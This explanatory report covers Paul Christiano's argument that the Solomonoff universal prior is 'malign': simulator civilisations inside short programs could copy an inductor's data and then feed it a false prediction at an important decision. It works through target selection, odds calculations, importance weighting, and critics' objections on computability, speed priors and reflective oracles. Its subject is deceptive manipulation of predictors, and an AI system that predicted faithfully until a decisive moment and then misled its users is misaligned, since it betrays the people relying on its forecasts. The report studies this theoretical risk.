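# How simulators trying to manipulate the universal prior would choose which inductors to target

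## What an inductor is, and how simulators inside a hypothesis could affect it

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of bits, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a general starting point for prediction. To predict how a sequence continues, one considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and an *inductor* is any person or device that predicts this way.

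In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew an odd consequence from the definition. Some short programs compute whole universes, and some of those universes may have intelligent inhabitants. Such inhabitants might arrange events so that the program containing them predicts an inductor's data correctly for a long time and then, at a moment of their choosing, predicts something false. Christiano calls them "consequentialists". The name *simulators* fits their task better, since they would have to simulate other worlds to find anyone worth misleading. They would never see the inductor, and they would never learn whether the attempt worked. How they could choose targets under those conditions is a question in decision theory and the theory of induction, and people have argued about it mostly in blog and forum posts. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong,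 lists ten posts from 2018 to April 2025, with titles running from *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* to *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

### From programs to predictions

The definition starts from a universal machine, a computer that can run any program at all, provided the program comes in its own language. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the machine as taking in a steady stream of input bits and putting out a stream of output bits. Let the input be coin flips. The chance that the first ℓ flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior M then gives a string x the total chance that the machine, fed on such flips, prints something that begins with x:

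M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where p runs over the minimal programs whose output begins with x and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

"Minimal" means that no shorter initial part of p makes the machine print x. Without that condition, the sum would count the same flips twice.

To predict, the inductor conditions on its *observation string*, the bits it has seen so far. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1) divided by M(x). (M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more. Rescaling the two numbers repairs this.)

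*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses the string 0101 as an illustration. Suppose that only two programs begin by printing it, a 5-bit program that continues with 0 and an 8-bit program that continues with 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of 0, a probability of 8/9. In general, a program that is k bits shorter than its rival is favoured by odds of 2^k to 1, which is about a thousand to one for ten bits and a million to one for twenty. The weights of programs that make the same prediction add up, so if three different 8-bit programs continued with 1, the odds for 0 would shrink to 8 to 3.

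More data changes these odds only by eliminating programs. A program that prints one wrong bit drops out of the sum, and the remaining programs keep the same relative weights. If two hypotheses both match a million bits of camera footage, the ratio of their weights is still the one set by their lengths. So as long as simulators copy an inductor's data without error, the hypothesis containing them loses no weight relative to the correct explanation.

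No computer can evaluate M exactly, and Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can even approach its predictions steadily from below. Christiano therefore has in mind inductors who reason about what the prior would imply, as a mathematician can reason about a number without writing out its digits. The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, because program length does. Any universal machine can run another's programs after reading a fixed interpreter, so the shortest programs for a string on two machines differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. Sterkenburg points out that the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign to a single string can be anything, depending on the machines. Two inductors with the same footage but different universal machines may therefore be quite different targets.

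### The intended hypothesis

An inductor who points a camera at a street hopes that the weight will end up on the *intended hypothesis*, a program that computes the real universe and reads off the camera's signal. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, formalised this idea. One program generates the universe, a second extracts what a particular observer records, and the goal is to minimise the sum of their lengths. To show why the second program is necessary, Hutter considers a program that prints the whole numbers in binary, one after another. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But nobody can use it to predict anything until someone specifies where in the output to look, which takes about as many bits as the record itself.

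In a universe with sensible laws the address is far shorter. Hutter estimates that listing every star that has ever existed by date of birth and giving the Sun's position takes about 75 bits. Earth's place among eight planets takes 3 more and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Specifying a camera takes more bits than that. The program also needs some definition of a star and a person before it can list them, and then it has to turn a patch of physics into the right bits. Christiano gives the example of a universe whose physics is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A dataset on a hard drive would then be the magnetisation of a small piece of moving matter, and a program would need a great deal of extra machinery to read it. Xu similarly judges that when a program computes the universe to predict what one person types next,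 picking out the typing is the part that takes many bits.

Whether location takes up most of the total length depends on how short a description of physics can be. In a 2016 post, Christiano guesses that Turing machines with two to four states can produce universes rich enough for life, and such a machine takes only a few dozen bits to write down. If our own physics is anywhere near that simple, finding and reading the sensor takes up most of the length. But Hutter estimates 20,000 bytes for a plain program covering the standard model of particle physics and gravity, and perhaps a tenth of that for the shortest one. That is still 16,000 bits, compared with 111 for the address.

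The gap matters less in a contest with simulators than it appears from these numbers, because the simulators' hypothesis must also specify a universe. If that universe takes about as many bits to specify as the inductor's, those bits cancel, and the intended hypothesis is left with only the bits needed to find and read one sensor. If the simulators' universe is much simpler, the extra bits needed to specify the inductor's physics also count against the intended hypothesis, unless the simulators need just as many bits to single out the inductor's universe among all those they might study.

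### Christiano's argument

The shortest program for a given output sometimes produces it indirectly. Xu invents a programming language in which the programmer must type every letter ten times. For almost any task, the shortest program in that language uses one command to start ordinary Python and does the rest in Python. If Xu's language had a safety property that Python lacks, the shortest programs would not have it. Christiano claims that the shortest program that outputs an inductor's data may similarly work by simulating another universe with its own inhabitants.

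In this argument, a short program computes a large universe with simple laws. The universal prior does not penalize long running times, so the program can run long enough for life to appear somewhere in that universe and spread until its descendants control much of what happens. The program also needs an *output channel*, a rule that turns events in the universe into output bits. Xu's examples include one cell of the Game of Life, sampled at a fixed interval, and whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. Inhabitants who discover that their physics has a short description can infer that programs computing their universe have weight in universal priors, and that some of their actions will show up in those programs' output. They can then reproduce an inductor's observation string until it has to make an important prediction, and write something else at that point.

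A program that predicts well and then deceives need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because nobody has to write the deception into the program. Its inhabitants arrive at the deception by themselves, and the hypothesis is penalised only according to how likely they are to do so. In the comments under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, Christiano estimates that a civilisation with only a 1% probability of making the attempt loses about 7 bits.

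Christiano is least sure whether such civilisations would bother trying to influence inductors. An inductor who only reasons about the prior never runs the simulators' universe, so the simulators' choice affects the inductor only if the inductor can work out what they would choose. That may or may not give the simulators a reason to act. The problem of choosing targets arises only if simulators exist and want influence, so the rest of this report assumes both.

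### Two unknowns and no feedback

The simulators must choose whose observation string to reproduce. Inductors may exist in many universes, each with its own data and universal machine, and output that matches none of their data has no effect on them. The simulators must also decide where to write the string, because they do not know which events in their universe the program reads as output.

The simulators cannot learn the output channel by experiment. Consider all the programs that compute the same universe and differ only in their rule for printing bits. The machine's working memory goes through the same history in every one of them, because the output tape is write-only and nothing printed on it affects that history. The inhabitants therefore have the same experiences whichever rule applies. Christiano describes the simulators as living in an infinite number of Turing machines at once,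 and as caring only about the total weight of those that print the string they want.

The simulators also cannot observe the inductor, because it is outside their universe. They can at most compute what inductors elsewhere would be like. Christiano imagines them spending billions of years on this, simulating the histories of other civilisations to learn which universal machines people tend to define, how people connect the prior to sensors, and which of their decisions depend on the prior.

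The critical post proposes survival as one possible source of evidence for the simulators. If somebody runs their program to make predictions and stops once it prints a wrong bit, then the simulators' continued existence is a sign that their output has matched so far. A deliberate false prediction would also end their own existence. Christiano answers that nobody runs the relevant machines; the inductor reasons about them. Conditioning removes a program from a sum but doesn't change the history that program defines. He adds that the simulators would target channels that have not yet begun to print, like a camera that hasn't been built. If he is right, survival is not evidence about the output, and the simulators have only their own reasoning to go on.

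### The odds between the two hypotheses

For any one inductor, let *a* be the total prior weight, on its universal machine, of the programs whose output the simulators control, and let *q* be the share of that output they give to the inductor's observation string. Let *m* be the weight of the intended hypothesis, and *V* the value to the simulators of swaying the inductor's decision.

Programs of total weight a × q print the inductor's observation string because the simulators chose it. The intended hypothesis prints the same string with weight m. Neither has made an error, so the odds between them are

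simulators : intended = aq / m.

Specifying a share of one in N takes log₂ N bits, so if simulators copy a quadrillion inductors equally, each share takes about 50 bits and q is about 2^(−50). Suppose, for illustration, that the bits needed to specify physics cancel, that the intended hypothesis needs only Hutter's 111 bits beyond those, and that a is 2^(−40). Then aq is 2^(−90) and m is 2^(−111), so the odds favor the simulators by 2^21, or about two million to one. The odds would be even if q were 2^(−71).

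The 40 bits in that example are invented, and the published guesses about *a* are far apart. Christiano's 2016 post puts the weight at more than one in a million or one in a billion, which is 20 to 30 bits, after setting aside programs that do nothing interesting. Xu estimates about 16 bytes for a Game of Life universe with a starting pattern and a sampling rule, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) a reasonable range. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Even so, thousands of bits of uncertainty in *a* produce the same uncertainty in the odds, which can change which side wins.

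If no third hypothesis has comparable weight, the simulators' share of the inductor's belief is *aq* / (*aq* + *m*), so once they lead, a large lead is hardly better than a moderate one. Christiano's example in the thread under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* has them ahead by 1,000 to 1, which gives them 99.9% of the posterior. Halving their weight would still leave them 99.8%. Multiplying the share by *V* gives a rough value for the attempt, so an inductor with a very large *V* can be worth pursuing at poor odds, and one whose decisions are trivial is worth little at any odds. Simulators set *q* themselves and can raise *a* by guessing well about output channels. They must estimate *m* and *V*, which depend on the inductor's universe, machine and decisions, without being able to observe the inductor.

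## How simulators would look for inductors they cannot observe

Simulators who want to influence an inductor have to work out its exact observation string from inside their own universe. In 2021 Christiano responded to his critics with a story about a civilisation that does this.

### The search in Christiano's story

The civilisation lasts for an enormous time, spreads through its universe and works out all of that universe's fundamental physics. It finds that the physical laws have an extremely short description in one particular model of computation. Christiano's example is a Turing machine with 22 states.

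Turing machines are foreign to these simulators. They know of them because they have simulated and studied astronomical numbers of other civilisations, of which perhaps one in a million defines computation this way. They see nothing natural or meaningful in a small Turing machine, which to them is the kind of object people invent while doing computer science. A universe that a very small Turing machine can produce therefore looks to them like an entry in somebody's universal prior. Christiano doesn't treat this clue as decisive, because other simple structures could produce the same physics.

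Every universal machine gives the simulators' universe some weight, and learning which machines give it a large weight helps them narrow their search, whatever they conclude about their own nature. Suppose their physics takes 30 bits to specify on a Turing machine and 300 bits in another civilisation's language. An inductor who uses Turing machines then gives their universe 2^270 times as much weight as one who uses the other language, so the simulators can drop inductors of the second kind before simulating any of them closely.

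The simulators closely study the remaining inductors, because small differences in how people connect the prior to sensors change the bits it receives. Two inductors who film the same street get different strings if one camera records pixels row by row and the other column by column.

The simulators then draw a sample, which Christiano describes as picking civilisations at random, finding the inputs to which they apply the universal prior, and reweighting these by how much the simulators stand to gain. With enough computing power, they could do this literally by rejection sampling, drawing from a broad distribution and discarding every draw that fails a test. If one universe in 2^30 contains an inductor worth targeting, they run about a billion universes for each one they keep. They record the inductor's observation string, add the continuation they want it to believe, and write the result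 into their own universe wherever a program might read it.

Simulators must discard unimportant strings to have much influence. Christiano points out elsewhere that if they picked programs at random and copied the output, they would reproduce the universal prior on a small scale, controlling a small fraction of the weight behind every string and having almost no influence on any prediction. Discarding the unimportant strings concentrates their weight on the rest, and he expects the gain to exceed what they lose by controlling so little of the total weight.

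A commenter on his original argument objected that, to know whether a simulated universe will ever contain an inductor, the simulators would have to solve something like the halting problem. No general procedure can decide whether a program ever stops. But the simulators can set a deadline for each run and give up when it passes. They then miss every inductor who appears later, so the search favours inductors who arise early, in universes that take little compute to run.

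### Exact strings and general knowledge

Christiano thinks literal sampling would most likely be intractable, in which case the simulators would face an extremely complex scientific project lasting billions of years. In a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls such a science "metacosmology". In her allegory, wizards summon a highly intelligent being who wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water. It works out which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life and what sort of civilisations arise there. It can't predict any one of those universes in detail, but it can estimate statistics over all of them. The being is in the inductor's position and uses the theory to infer what its simulators want. Simulators could use the same theory to learn what inductors are like.

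From statistics of this kind, the simulators can learn which universal machines are common and what people use predictions for. They can't work out an hour of somebody's camera footage this way, and a program that prints one wrong bit drops out of the inductor's sum. If general reasoning settles all but *k* bits of a string, the simulators can do no better than divide their output among the 2^*k* candidates, which cuts their odds against the intended hypothesis by a factor of 2^*k*. In the earlier illustration they led by a factor of 2^21, so 21 unsettled bits would cancel that lead, and a single uncompressed photograph contains millions of bits. The simulators can therefore use general knowledge to decide where to look, but they still need something close to a full simulation to get the string.

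Chance events are an exception. If the inductor's physics is random, even a perfect simulation produces only one of many possible histories, and the simulators must guess which one occurred. But if a thousand coin-flip events have affected the string, the intended hypothesis must specify the same thousand bits, so the relative odds don't change. Ignorance lowers the simulators' odds only when it concerns facts that the inductor's laws and starting conditions determine but the simulators haven't computed.

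### What the search costs

An early critic on LessWrong doubted that the search would be worth the computing power. The simulators would have to run all kinds of universes to learn which ones they care about and where inductors make momentous decisions. They may also have to simulate their own universe to choose output channels. They would gain only a small influence over someone's beliefs, since many other civilisations with opposing values are competing for it. They might prefer to use that power for things they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

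Christiano replied that the computations take few resources in total, because the simulators can run them once and broadcast the results over many output channels. Xu likewise treats the resources needed as roughly fixed and weighs them against influence over a great many universes. Xu adds that a civilisation with a lot of computing power may find it easy to predict inductors in universes simpler than its own.

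These replies address only part of the work. The simulators need to learn only once which kinds of inductor exist, but they must recover an observation string for each target, and sending one inductor's string down a thousand channels doesn't help them recover another's. Christiano agrees that recovering the strings is the difficult part. He thinks the search over possible universes is easier, and that the hardest cases are those in which an exact historical simulation predicts much better than a rough one and takes a great deal of computation to run.

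He concludes that if history takes a lot of computation to simulate, the universal prior might be harmless when someone conditions it on real data, because the simulators' less demanding versions would contain errors and the data would rule them out. An inductor who only reasons about the prior would get no such protection, because it can't run the programs and so is no better placed than the simulators to tell whether a simulated history is exactly right. Simulators could therefore target it with much less computation.

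Christiano also argues that a search can be out of reach for most civilisations without changing the outcome. If only one simulating universe in ten has the resources, the simulators as a group lose log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Several independent obstacles of that size would matter, though. With seven, the simulators would lose about 23 bits, more than the whole lead in the illustration. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists several requirements that could be such obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, life must evolve in it fairly early, its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can't directly affect, and they must have access to a lot of computing power. Nobody has estimated how rare each of these is among universes that meet the others.

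Christiano replies to the objection that the return is small by arguing that if few civilisations try to manipulate the prior, each gets a lot of influence. If many try, manipulators hold most of the weight, which is his main point. This argument works only if the search for inductors takes few resources. Civilisations stop joining in once the expected gain no longer justifies the resources they would use, and if the search takes many resources, that can happen while the intended hypothesis still has more weight than the manipulators.

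### Computable simulators and an uncomputable prior

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has a more basic objection. Simulators live inside a program, so they can compute only what programs can compute. The universal prior is uncomputable, so they can't use it or simulate anyone else using it. It is therefore unclear what they would look for when they search for universes in which someone uses it.

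The inductors' universes might contain hypercomputers, devices that compute what no program can, in which case the simulators cannot run those universes. Or the universes might be computable, and the people in them use some substitute for the universal prior. Nostalgebraist thinks Christiano and Xu have the second possibility in mind. The simulators would then be studying people who use the substitute. The simulators' behaviour certainly affects the universal prior, which includes their program, but nobody has shown that it affects the substitute.

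One commenter replied that the prior has a natural approximation, which is to run the first N programs for N steps each and add up the weights of those that have printed the string so far. This sum rises towards the true value as N grows. Nostalgebraist answered that nobody knows at any finite stage how far the sum is from the true value. Predictions are even harder to approximate, since no procedure approaches them steadily, even from below.

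### Fast approximations and slow universes

Nostalgebraist also argues that a practical substitute for the universal prior would disfavour the simulators. Anyone who needs an answer by a deadline has to ignore programs that would run past it, and will probably want to favour fast programs among the rest. A program that computes a universe is very slow, because it has to simulate whole galaxies and the evolution of life in one of them before it outputs anything useful. So the inductors whom simulators can study use methods that give the simulators hardly any weight.

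Xu describes the speed prior, a variant of the universal prior, as penalising a program by the logarithm of its running time on top of its length. A program that takes 2^200 steps to reach the point therefore loses 200 bits, far more than a 21-bit lead could offset.

But the intended hypothesis also has to compute a universe, so it faces a similar penalty. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant proposes an inductor that gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length N that run for at most T steps. It keeps Solomonoff induction's main guarantee, that its total excess error relative to any program within those limits is at most that program's description length in bits. Another participant points out that this time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis because it is so inefficient to compute. Such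 an inductor ends up favoring quick rules of thumb over both the simulators and the intended hypothesis.

A defender of Christiano's argument objected that some methods of induction have no bias towards speed. Physicists, for example, accept theories whose exact consequences no computer could work out. They judge a theory by its simplicity, then look for approximations that yield predictions. An inductor who estimates the universal prior this way never runs the simulators' universe, so that universe's slowness doesn't count against it. This objection answers nostalgebraist only for inductors who reason about programs without running them.

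Inductors who reason about the simulators instead of running them have to work out what the simulators would write. Charlie Steiner, a writer on LessWrong, thinks this is hard even in theory, because the output is a string of bits whose long-term effects are obscure, and he sees no way to find it without running the simulators' machine. Christiano suggests an intermediate case, in which the inductor simulates only the early history of some civilisations, checks whether they commit themselves to manipulating the prior, and reasons from there about what they do later. This takes far less computation than running the whole search. It also gives the civilisations an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment, because someone really is running that part of their history and acting on the result. Christiano thinks this may be the most robust version of his argument.

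### Simulations that contain themselves

Even if an inductor does run programs, including the simulators' own, the simulators have to simulate a universe containing a computer that runs a program containing themselves in order to watch it. Each layer includes irrelevant material that also has to be simulated, so the innermost copy runs more slowly than the original.

If the program runs for T₀ steps before its inhabitants start their simulation, and each step of the inner copy then takes *s* steps of their own universe, they see step *t* of the copy at step T₀ + *st*, which is always later than *t*. If *s* is 1,000, they watch their own billionth step after more than a trillion steps. By the time they see the inductor read a particular bit, they output that bit long ago and can no longer change it.

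Nostalgebraist allows that the simulators might infer where to write without observing the inductor, since a channel that an inductor has read once is likely to be read again. Deciding what to write is much harder, because they would have to forecast the inductor's world over an extremely long period that their simulation hasn't reached.

Steiner avoids the loop by imagining a universe that is computable except for an oracle that returns the probabilities given by the universal prior. The oracle has no effect until somebody consults it, so an ordinary program can compute the universe's history up to the first query. His simulators stop there, read the string on which the person is about to condition, and write it into their own universe, followed by the continuation they want. They can do this without simulating themselves or computing anything uncomputable.

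Stopping at the query also helps against inductors who have no oracle and run programs up to a limit of T steps. Before such an inductor starts its calculation, its universe contains no copy of the simulators. They only have to get the string written in time. If the inductor's history up to the query takes *t*₀ steps, they need

T > T₀ + *st*₀.

So the inductor must spend more steps on this one calculation than it would take to simulate its universe's entire history up to that point. A computer that is a small part of an ordinary universe falls far short of that, unless the universe lasts vastly longer after the query than it did before. Steiner mentions one kind of universe that would qualify, which has a great deal of computing power and inhabitants patient enough to pause everything for the calculation.

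Later queries are harder to target, since the history after the first query depends on the oracle's answer. If the simulators control that answer, they know it and can continue the simulation. If they don't, Steiner has them simulate the aftermath of every possible answer and write a separate string for each, which adds one bit to their hypothesis for every bit the oracle returns. This doesn't put their hypothesis at a disadvantage, because the answers look like noise to any program and the intended hypothesis must encode them too. But it does multiply the simulators' work, because a hundred bits of answers lead to 2^100 different aftermaths. The first person in a universe to consult an oracle is therefore far easier to target than the thousandth, unless the simulators controlled the answers in between. Steiner's simulators have no interest in universes where nobody ever finds an oracle.

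### Coarse models of deeper layers

Steiner's method gives the simulators the string. They also want to know what the inductor will believe, which depends on the other programs in its sum. Some of those programs contain other simulators making the same calculation. Nostalgebraist suspects that nobody inside a search can reason about the whole search well enough to steer it. If someone could, the search would be unnecessary, because they could be asked for the result.

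A defender compared the simulators to one of ten experts who advise a government. The expert can guess which signals officials trust and where colleagues are weak without building a replica of the government and hiring nine clones. Someone objected that the other nine are guessing too. The defender answered that this makes it a simultaneous-move game, which people can play well.

Another commenter offered a geometry problem as an analogy. Several people must find the volume of a pyramid. Each knows different facts about it, and knows what sort of facts the others have. A good geometer can tell who can solve the problem exactly and who can only set bounds, without modelling anyone's thoughts. This works because everyone is perfect at geometry and the problem has one answer. The analogy applies to the simulators only if they assume that their rivals all play their best moves, and that those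 moves follow from public facts such as which universes are simple.

Nostalgebraist put his doubt more precisely with an idea from applied mathematics. Engineers often solve an idealised problem and treat the difference from reality as a small correction. This fails for problems called singular, where any correction, however small, changes the result qualitatively. If you ignore the friction in air because it is slight, you leave out the thin layer of slow air around a wing and get the forces on the wing badly wrong. He thinks the simulators' problem is singular. Their approximate model of the prior contains other simulators with a rougher model, which contains others with a rougher model still. What happens in the outermost layer depends on whether this series converges, and he doesn't know whether it does.

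The defender's counterexample is a chess program, which has to model an opponent who is modeling it and can't follow that regress to the end. One successful method searches a few moves ahead and then assumes that both sides play at random. The program plays well despite this absurd assumption, and it plays better with a better model of the deeper layers. The defender adds that the same algorithm usually finds equilibria in games with simultaneous moves, where the regress has no end.

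In chess, the random games end in real wins and losses, which correct the crude model, and a programmer can test the result against opponents. Simulators get no such feedback. The example still shows that an infinite regress can be harmless, and the defender claims only that this is a reasonable starting assumption.

How much a crude model hurts the simulators depends on what they use it for. If they get the observation string wrong, the manipulation fails. An error in their estimate of an inductor's prior only makes them devote too many or too few resources to that inductor, which they can tolerate. Errors in choosing the continuation are intermediate in severity, because the inductor may believe a badly chosen false prediction and still make a decision that doesn't benefit the simulators.

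### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles let agents predict one another without an infinite regress. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle about other programs of the same type. Given a program M and a number *p*, the oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. M may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

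The oracle can remain consistent even when a program is built to contradict it. Suppose M asks whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always return 1 and M would always return 0, which is a contradiction. If it were below one half, the oracle would always return 0 and M would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, with the oracle answering at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that is consistent in this way for all such programs at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the proof to programs with more than two possible outputs.

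With such an oracle, one can define a universal prior whose programs include universes containing inductors that use that same prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) does this for agents that start from a prior favouring simple universes, and proves that such agents can predict one another consistently. Simulators in one of these universes could query the oracle to learn what an inductor will believe, instead of running the inductor. In the comments under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano says that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle seems to leave the same problem.

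Nostalgebraist would point out that this is a different prior, because it ranges over programs with an oracle. Another participant in the discussion of his post worried that simulators who send a message through such a system could send only noise. If a civilisation sees its own future in the oracle and does the opposite, the consistent solution is the one in the example above, in which every outcome is equally likely and the oracle gives no information.

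The doubter added that a civilisation which does what the oracle predicts can have many consistent solutions, called fixed points, and that there is no way to tell which one the oracle will pick. The other side replied that if a civilisation has 2^100 possible actions and only two are fixed points, someone who works this out has gone from 100 bits of uncertainty to one, and so has learned 99 bits. The doubter answered that the oracle can narrow down its predictions only to the extent that they don't depend on its own output. The other side pointed out that equilibria in ordinary games narrow down what players will do even though each player's choice depends on the others', and the doubter accepted this. Neither wrote down a formal model.

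If M did what the oracle indicates instead of the opposite, there would be three consistent solutions: M always returns 1, M always returns 0, or M returns each half the time. The first two are perfectly informative. Noise is forced only on a program that tries to defy its own prediction, which simulators have no reason to do. They gain by being predictable, because an inductor who reasons about the prior but can't tell what they would write has no reason to expect their false continuation. Rival simulators with opposed aims are more likely to produce noise, if each tries to do what the other hasn't foreseen.

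The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which of the possible fixed points an inductor uses. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Simulators who share the inductor's oracle can query it, but simulators in an ordinary computable universe have no oracle and must guess which fixed point the inductor uses.

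Simulators could try to compute a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that no reflective oracle is computable but that one is limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on its answers. The simulators could not tell from the program when the guesses had settled, and the inductor may be using a different oracle anyway. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* predicts that lacking an oracle would also hamper simulators' dealings with one another, because civilisations in computable universes may find it hard to reason about each other without one when several want the same inductor.

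## Weighting inductors by what their predictions control

Simulators who have collected a large sample of inductors still have to decide how much of their output to give each one. Under the rule in Christiano's 2016 post, they look across the universes they care about for places where somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision. They give each place a share of their output proportional to its importance to them times the weight that the inductor's version of the prior gives to their own universe and output channel.

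Let the subscript i mark the quantities that belong to inductor number i. That inductor's share of the output is then

qᵢ = wᵢVᵢaᵢ / Σ wⱼVⱼaⱼ, where j runs over all the candidates.

V and a mean the same as before. The new factor w is the weight the simulators give an inductor's universe before considering what they could gain there. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are in universes that the simulators count equally. Swaying A's decision is worth 1 unit to them, and swaying B's or C's is worth 8. The simulators' programs have weight 2^(−40) on the universal machines of A and B, but only 2^(−50) on C's. B then gets about 89% of the output, A gets 11%, and C gets less than 0.1%, although C's decision is worth as much as B's.

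The simulators don't have to base the weight w on any programming language, which Christiano regards as an advantage for them. After billions of years of thought, they can use whichever weighting of possible worlds they believe is right, while the inductor has to weight every universe by its program length on one particular machine. If the inductor's own universe takes 20 more bits to describe on that machine than under a better weighting, the intended hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight it should, and the advantage of simulators who use the better weighting is a million times larger.

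V depends on the simulators' values as well as on the inductor. Christiano has in mind decisions that determine what happens to astronomical resources. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of an inductor who asks which program to write and run next. Simulators who control the answer could get the inductor to run a program that serves their aims or contains copies of themselves. For V to be large, the prediction must also be able to change the decision, so an inductor who governs a galaxy but would do the same thing whatever it predicted is worth nothing to the simulators.

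*Importance weighting* means concentrating on strings that inductors use for consequential decisions. People who discuss Christiano's argument usually call it the "anthropic update", a term they also use for the weighting by universal machine.

### Why a favourable universal machine makes a better target

Universal machines help simulators decide both which inductors to study closely and how to divide their output. Xu recommends that simulators find a universe whose version of the prior gives the simulators' own universe a very short description, which makes *a* large.

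Under Christiano's rule, the odds against the intended hypothesis, aq/m, depend on the square of *a*, because the rule makes q proportional to *a*. If the simulators' programs weigh a thousand times as much on one inductor's machine as on another's, that inductor gets a thousand times as much of the output and gives each part of it a thousand times as much weight. Other things being equal, the simulators' odds are a million times better there.

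That is more than the simulators need. They could reach equal odds with the two inductors by giving the favourable one a thousandth of the other's share. So the factor *a* is useful for choosing which inductors to include, but much less so for dividing output among them. Christiano proposes weighting by "something like" importance, and his argument doesn't depend on exact proportions.

Suppose an inductor uses the universal prior to predict a sequence that some program generates without any randomness. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, and that changing the universal machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. In that sense, prediction works on any universal machine.

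But the theorem limits only the total number of errors, not when they happen. If the shortest program for an inductor's data is 16,000 bits long, the theorem allows thousands of wrong predictions, and simulators need only one, at the moment of an important decision. The theorem's guarantee can hold for two inductors even if one gives the simulators 2^270 times as much weight as the other.

### What simulators gain by ignoring most strings

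To reproduce an inductor's observation string, simulators must correctly identify the laws of the inductor's universe, the outcomes of its chance events, and the location of the sensor. One commenter on the original argument doubted that intelligence could help with any of these, because intelligence turns observations into good choices and the simulators have no observations of the inductor. To the commenter, they seemed to be guessing, like every other program in the prior.

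Christiano replied that the rest of the prior involves the same three guesses, so the simulators are no worse off up to this point. Their intelligence helps in the next step, when they decide which universes and locations to discard.

Xu describes the same gain as a trade. According to a no-free-lunch theorem, no method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible distributions over strings. Simulators that predict better than the prior in some universes must therefore predict worse than it in others. But they lose nothing by predicting badly in a universe without life, or in one whose inhabitants never use the prior.

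For example, suppose the prior gives equal probability to a thousand strings, an inductor will make an important decision after observing one of them, and nobody will condition on the other 999. Simulators who put all their output on the important string give it a thousand times the probability that the prior does. They give the other strings no probability, which would be a terrible forecast if anyone used it.

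The trade is possible because the definition of the universal prior does not depend on whether anybody will use it. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* identifies this as the weakness that simulators could exploit. Anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of our universe, yet the prior has no bias towards data that an inductor could observe. The post concludes, with many reservations, that this omission lends the malign prior argument some credence. A program without simulators could also discard unimportant strings directly, and would then compete with the simulators.

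### The condition for winning everywhere

The odds formula gives the size of the gain. Suppose first that all the important inductors use the same universal machine, so that *a* is the same for each. Let M be the sum of the weights of their intended hypotheses, which is roughly the probability that a program drawn at random from the prior prints the observation string of an important inductor.

Let the simulators draw programs from the prior and keep only those that print such a string. A string whose intended hypothesis has weight m then comes up with probability m/M, so its share of the output is q = m/M, and the odds are

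aq / m = a(m/M) / m = a / M.

The weight m cancels. The simulators have the same odds against every important inductor, however hard its sensor is to describe.

In one comment, Christiano supposes that one string in a quadrillion is important. This makes M about 2^(−50). If *a* is 2^(−40), as in the earlier illustration, the simulators lead by 2^10, or about a thousand to one. A camera that takes 111 bits to locate gets a share of 2^(−61), and one that takes 90 bits gets a share of 2^(−40). The camera that is easier to locate gets two million times as much output, but its intended hypothesis is also two million times as heavy. (The earlier illustration gave two million to one for the 111-bit camera because it divided the output equally among a quadrillion inductors, which favours manipulation of those with obscure cameras.)

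If *a* is greater than M, the simulators can therefore dominate every important prediction at once. If *a* is smaller than M, they can't do this however they divide their output. To lead with a particular inductor, they need aq to exceed m. The shares q add up to at most 1, so summing this inequality over all the inductors they lead with shows that the intended hypotheses of those inductors have a total weight below *a*. That is less than a fraction a/M of the total weight M. If *a* is a thousandth of M, the simulators can win at most a thousandth of the important predictions and must decide which ones to give up.

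That fraction measures weight, not the number of inductors or the value of their decisions. A million inductors with obscure sensors may together weigh less than one whose sensor is easy to specify, and the simulators might win all million. Still, someone who sees their situation as a typical draw from the important strings has little to fear when *a* is well below M. Christiano accepts this, saying that simulators in that position might take over a few predictions, but only a tiny fraction unless *a* and M were very close.

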